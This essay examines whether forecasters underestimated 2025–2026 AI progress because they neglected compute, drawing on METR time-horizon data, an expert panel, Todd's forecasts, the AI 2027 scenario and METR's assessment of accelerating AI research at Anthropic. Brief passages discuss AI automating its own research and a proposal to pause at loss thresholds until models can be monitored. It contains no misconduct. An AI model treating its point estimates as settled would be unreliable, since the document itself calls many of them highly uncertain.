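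DeepSeek's models are a small example of what this training could do. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training its V3 model further, which raised total compute by about 18%, from 3.4 × 10²⁴ to 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. METR measured a 50% time horizon of 18 minutes for V3 and 27 minutes for R1. A gain of that size takes almost four months at the usual pace of one doubling every seven months, while frontier training compute normally grows 18% in about six weeks. The confidence intervals for the two models overlap a great deal, so this is only an illustration.

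Developers also began to use much more inference compute in these months, which gives some support to the compute explanation. Epoch says its data can't separate the effects of inference compute, heavier use of reinforcement learning and long written-out reasoning, because all three arrived together. Developers may also have used the chips they bought in 2023 for the experiments that led to reasoning models. These points make compute more important as a cause of progress, but they would not have helped a forecaster in 2023 who was following the size of training runs, which kept growing at about the old rate.

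Progress didn't accelerate on the fourth measure, which comes from WeirdML, a test in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. This weakens the case for a general cause such as compute. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where developers can easily use reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. If larger training runs had driven the acceleration, progress on WeirdML would probably have sped up too, though Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

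### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has been collecting forecasts since mid-2025 from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute also asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions.

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years ahead of the forecast. There were only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. A reader commented that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them, which makes the jump look smaller. But other models soon scored higher, and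 the record was 53% by the end of 2025.

The panel's forecasts of time horizons were also too low. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest task that any model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, with 1.5 hours as the starting point. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

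Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months is one doubling every seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend for tasks that models complete half the time. The experts' forecast therefore seems to continue the trend from before the acceleration. Someone who knew the true path of training compute could still make this mistake, because compute had stayed on its old trend.

The experts expected progress to slow a lot after 2026. They gave even odds that a model would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, only about one and a quarter doublings beyond their forecast for the end of 2026. Some of them may have expected compute growth to slow. If so, and if the 2030 forecast also proves too low, compute could still account for part of the error.

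The institute did ask the panel about data centres. The median expert expected the capacity of the world's largest ones to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Superforecasters said 86 and the public 83. The experts' figure is well within the International Energy Agency's projected range of 62 to 108 gigawatts, so the panel wasn't ignoring the growth in data centres. But capacity is a poor guide to the size of a single training run, so most panellists could have forecast capacity about right without having a good estimate of training-run size.

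Across the three groups, higher forecasts of data-centre capacity did not consistently go with earlier forecasts of AI capability. The superforecasters expected slightly less capacity than the experts, but they expected eight-hour tasks in 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. The public expected nearly as much capacity as the superforecasters but gave a date of 2037. Comparing three medians is weak evidence, and the institute collected these answers several months apart.

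### A forecaster who expected scaling to continue

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, is a clearer case because he had thought carefully about compute. In March 2025 he argued that pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference compute and better software around the models would all keep driving progress until 2028, and so far they have. That August he joined LEAP and made formal forecasts. He later scored his own forecasts and other people's in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

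| Question | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | On track in October 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Possibly too high |

His forecasts for both benchmarks were higher than most of the panel's but still far too low. Scores on FrontierMath passed his forecast for the end of 2026 a year early.

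The FrontierMath scores are hard to compare because Epoch AI changed the test in between. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. If models could never get credit for a flawed problem, no model could have scored much above 57% on the main part of the old version. Some of the rise to 94% may therefore come from the corrections, and Todd's forecast of 97% for 2030 may have been impossible on the test he was forecasting. His forecast for 2026 was still too low, since models beat it on the old version. Models are now close to the maximum score on the new version too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the new version's hardest tier.

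One of the two main reasons Todd gives for his errors is that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend did last. The record on Epoch's index was 154 in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That is about 14 points a year.

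Taking the midpoint between 8.3 and 15.5 points a year, about 12, explains only part of his miss on FrontierMath. From August 2025 to the end of 2026, that rate would put him about five points too low on the index, or about four months behind, but his FrontierMath forecast was at least a year behind. Some of the remaining gap arose because AI has improved faster at mathematics than on the index as a whole. Lee reports a score of 170 for GPT-6 Astra on a version of the index that uses only mathematics.

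Todd's second reason is that he misjudged the shape of the curve. When a score is low and progress is steady, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%, so he expected low scores to stay low. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate.

Neither correction concerns chips or training budgets. Todd's argument already assumed that compute would keep growing, so replacing his projected compute growth with the actual growth would probably have changed his forecasts very little. His forecast for revenue, which pays for compute, may even have been too high, while his benchmark forecasts were much too low.

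Todd's ranking of other forecasters fits the compute explanation somewhat better. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, though only slightly. The company heads know both their own training budgets and which unpublished methods are working, so their better record doesn't show which kind of knowledge helped.

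### Unsolved mathematics

Forecasters were furthest from the truth on research mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

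The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) were closer but still cautious. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd gave AI a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

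Neglecting compute could not by itself have produced a date like 2054. Training compute usually grows four- to fivefold a year, or 11- to 17-fold in the 21 months between the survey and the Navier–Stokes result. Even if budgets never rose again and algorithms never improved, chips getting 35% better each year would deliver the same increase in eight or nine years. A researcher who made those assumptions and knew how much compute the problem needed would have guessed 2033 or 2034, which leaves about twenty years of the error unexplained.

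Todd attributes his own miss to expecting a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Many of the researchers probably expected the same gap. If they believed that larger models of the current kind would never produce new ideas, a better forecast of compute would not have changed the date they predicted.

### A scenario that was too fast

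*AI 2027* tracked compute closely and erred in the opposite direction. This scenario, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes with many specific numbers how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both co-wrote the scenario, graded its first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Eli Lifland also made the 2021 forecast for MATH that was too low.

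For each prediction, they compared the actual pace of change with the scenario's. Overall, the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, with more data, they revised this to about 75%. The result depends on the averaging method. When they counted each prediction separately, instead of grouping similar ones first, their original data gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

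SWE-bench Verified was one of the measures that improved more slowly than forecast. The scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but they reached only 74.5%. The 80% time horizon almost exactly matched the path implied by the scenario's forecasting model, though it was well behind the published path, which contained an error.

Lifland and Kokotajlo found that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Their best guess was that no leading company had yet done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, but they were very unsure because companies say so little about training. If that guess is right, correcting the compute path would have slowed the scenario a little and made it more accurate. The rest of the overestimate has other causes. For example, they had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research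 in early 2025, and everything later in the scenario builds on that speed-up.

Todd paid attention to compute, yet his benchmark forecasts were much too low. *AI 2027* also followed compute closely and did not underestimate the pace of progress, which could support the compute explanation. But the two differed mostly in what they expected from the compute. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would soon speed up its own development, while Todd hedged between two trends.

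Todd still ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period, and it underestimated revenue. Its scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

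## The 2026 speed-up at Anthropic

Outsiders who forecast AI from compute usually have to guess how much each developer uses. In 2026 Anthropic let METR see its internal figures, including those for training compute. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had led the 2020 work on scaling laws. A month after METR's assessment, he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that outsiders had typically overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models.

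### How METR measured the speed-up

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment for the work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying it saw compute figures for each stage of training, so it could examine reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

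METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most of its tests have clear goals and checkable answers. Between March 2024 and October 2025, scores rose by about 15 points a year, close to the 14 points a year on Epoch AI's own index. After that they rose by about 29 points a year, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
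|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the benchmarks | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |

At the bottom of that range, there is hardly any speed-up to explain. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It offered two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later gains look larger, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

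The result also depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz writes that with only the public models, you could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, and otherwise continued at the same pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Including them also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier.

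### The compute finding and its missing evidence

METR considered training compute, hiring, data and algorithms as possible causes of the speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and Bot Mutiny both report that METR was confident that training compute had not grown fast enough to explain it.

The public can see the benchmark trend but can't check the compute finding, which relies on METR's reading of data that Anthropic supplied. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to 凤凰网, the removed material includes the evidence for the compute finding.

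A rough calculation makes the finding easier to believe. On the same assumptions as for the acceleration of 2024, effective compute normally grows 13.5-fold a year, including a threefold gain in efficiency. To make the index rise 1.9 times as fast without any extra help from algorithms, training compute would have had to grow by

13.5^1.9 ÷ 3 ≈ 47-fold a year

A developer would find it hard to do that even once. But if the true speed-up is only 1.4, growth of about 13-fold a year would be enough, and a single unusually large model could account for it.

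In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in spring 2026, Todd considered whether Anthropic had made Mythos unusually large, bringing forward gains that would otherwise have come later. He found this one of the two most plausible explanations. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times larger. METR had seen the compute figures for the whole period and still rejected faster growth in training compute, which is the best available evidence against Todd's explanation.

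METR was much less sure what had caused the speed-up. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 was due to AI doing research work, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. Other factors probably also mattered when the speed-up began in late 2025. The finding on compute would hold even if AI's true share were much smaller than 80%.

Anthropic itself seems to have underestimated the speed-up, and a lack of compute data can't have been the reason, because it knew exactly how much compute it had used. METR thought the company's public August risk report understated how much research had accelerated, according to 凤凰网. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. However, METR and Anthropic disagreed about the present, not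 about a forecast, and companies may be cautious in public documents.

### Less compute than outsiders thought

Kaplan wrote on 4 December that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ FLOP. He added that public estimates of these models' training compute have typically been too high.

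*backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) points to a later clarification that the figure includes post-training. If the figure excluded post-training, defenders of the compute explanation could argue that Anthropic had moved its compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

10²⁶ FLOP is not much by 2026 standards. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used five times as much in 2025, and that even Claude 3.5 Sonnet used more than a quarter as much in 2024.

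A forecaster who started from that estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and expected compute to grow 4.5-fold a year would have predicted 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a Claude model two years later. That is at least 5.5 times the compute of most of the 2026 models. If she also expected those models to be less capable than they were, compute's share of her error is negative, because a correct compute forecast would have made her expect even less of them.

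Overestimating compute while underestimating capability would be the opposite of compute neglect. Kaplan's statement shows that many outsiders overestimated Anthropic's compute, but not that the same people underestimated capability. Nobody seems to have published records of both estimates from the same people.

Predicting compute is also different from estimating it after a model comes out. In the discussion under backslashN's post, the commenter Vladimir Nesov says he had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for some of Anthropic's Opus models, based partly on what Anthropic charges and what the models probably cost to run. An estimate like that can be far too high without having influenced any earlier forecast. People may even have overestimated the compute because the models were so good.

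The word "most" in Kaplan's statement allows for exceptions, which could be the models that matter most. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. He uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP as a possible figure for Fable 5.0. If that is right, the forecaster in the example would have overestimated Fable's compute by a factor of only 1.8, which is close for a two-year forecast. But overestimating compute would still not explain why she underestimated the model.

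Some of the smaller models may also get part of their ability from larger ones. Nesov suggests that one version of Opus may have learned from Mythos 5. If so, that version's FLOP count leaves out some of the compute behind its ability, and the gain from algorithms is smaller than it looks.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with his claim about recent progress if researchers need a lot of compute to find better algorithms. That possibility is the strongest reply to METR's finding.

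### What the loss curves add

Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve in response to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss and wait at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

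Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures for some of these models.

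| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A forecaster with the true compute figures and a perfect scaling law would have anticipated GPT-4.5 and expected it to be the best of the four models. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points, but o3 beat GPT-4o by 22 points with almost the same loss as GPT-4o, and o3's reinforcement learning added little to its total compute.

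Anthropic's models show the same thing on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss, but their AECI scores are 130, 133 and 140.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, looked for this effect in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. That leaves about half of the progress to be explained by lower pretraining loss, which comes from both larger pretraining runs and better pretraining methods. Compute may also explain part of the progress among models with equally good pretraining, because reinforcement learning uses training compute too. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result holds for closed models.

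Since GPT-5.3, OpenAI's loss has been falling quickly again. This could support the compute explanation if larger training runs caused it, but better methods also lower the loss, and the two can't be told apart from the curve. Nesov suspects that new pretraining methods gave Anthropic's Opus 5.5 the equivalent of about three times as much compute. The curves are also imperfect evidence. OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of its curve is partly an artefact of the measurement.

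### The AI Futures Project's three revisions

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts with a model that projects effective compute and estimates when it will reach the level needed for an Automated Coder. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project revised its forecasts three times in 2026, each time to earlier dates.

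| Revision | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast | Eli Lifland's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The dates in the first three rows are medians. The last row is for a harder milestone, an AI that could replace both the programmers and the best human research team.

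In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave reasons for its changed forecasts that mostly concerned time horizons. METR had improved its measurements, and new models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete with 80% reliability, from three working years to one. None of the main reasons was that compute had grown faster than expected.

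The August revision changed the method more than the dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had become unhappy with time horizons because nobody knew how long a task an Automated Coder would need to handle. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds two other ways to estimate the effective compute an Automated Coder requires, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers.

They preferred the programming measure and also gave a simple version of it that leaves compute out altogether. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain has to go from 1 to 19, which takes

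log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

and gives May 2028. All three methods in the full model produced similar dates, which the authors found somewhat reassuring.

Less than three months later, METR's report surprised them. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. This follows roughly from METR's two figures, since 80% of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. In the *AI 2027* scenario, progress didn't reach that speed until about April 2027.

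Lifland and colleagues then kept only the runs of their model that matched the new estimate. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also changed the August model's parameters and structure to try to work out why it had been wrong, but reached no firm conclusions.

If METR is right about training compute, better compute figures would have done little to prevent this miss, unless the August model had assumed that compute growth would slow. The forecasters missed how fast AI was taking over research. The size of that miss is uncertain because the 1.7 figure depends on METR's guess of 80%, and much of the evidence for it is hidden.

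### Whether the missed input was compute for research

METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training. Anthropic could still have given its researchers much more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did, using a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

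If AI lets researchers do three times as much work, each unit of research compute becomes more valuable because there are more good ideas to test. A sensible company would also triple its research compute, and software would improve three times as fast. On a log scale, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportion attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute.

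Anthropic employees described this kind of work. One told METR that he now tries more ideas because writing the code for an idea and getting the experiment to run no longer takes a day or two. Another gives AI agents ten ideas at once to build and test. People who run more experiments probably need more compute.

The same formula affects estimates of how much AI must be helping. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if overall progress doubles while training compute grows at its old pace, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. She treats labour and research compute as equally important, so if research compute also grew at its old pace, AI would have to multiply researchers' work by the square of that speed-up, about four to nine times. She raises this to around ten because good ideas get harder to find. If Anthropic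 had increased research compute in step with labour, multiplying researchers' work by two or three might have been enough at first.

Anthropic's staff say that AI speeds them up about twelvefold. If that's accurate, it fits Cotra's version, in which no unusual growth in research compute is needed. But people may well exaggerate how much AI helps them, so their estimate isn't strong evidence against Tadepalli.

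A bigger weakness is that Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives. If extra chips were expensive or hard to get, Anthropic would have added fewer, and AI would account for more of the speed-up. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written article about the argument, reports that AI's share returns to 80% only if the cost of extra compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Tadepalli also doubts that a leading company would have taken more than a year to move its compute to where it was most useful.

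Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute of all kinds grew more than fourfold a year between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, so a lack of money was not obviously holding the company back. A forecaster who looked only at the size of training runs would have missed most of that growth. This is the reading of 2026 that most favours the compute-neglect explanation, but it requires defining compute neglect more broadly, to cover research as well as training.

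Even then, research compute accounts for only 36% of the acceleration. Its share could exceed half only if compute also caused most of the 20% that METR did not attribute to AI. In Tadepalli's account, Anthropic added the compute because AI had made its researchers more productive. Someone who didn't expect AI to do that would have had little reason to predict the extra compute. Even if they had known about it, they would have expected software to improve about 1.6 times as fast, but AI and compute together made it improve three times as fast.

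Forecasters who did count research compute also expected a smaller effect. Earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* put the overall speed-up at only 1.15 to 1.2, partly because experiments need compute as well as people. That may have been right at the time. But according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt, whose formula Tadepalli uses, expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. He can't have forgotten research compute, although he may have underestimated how much of it Anthropic would use.

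Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing its research compute for the months before and after October 2025. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its compute at only one point in time, so it can't show whether research compute began growing faster when its models began improving faster.
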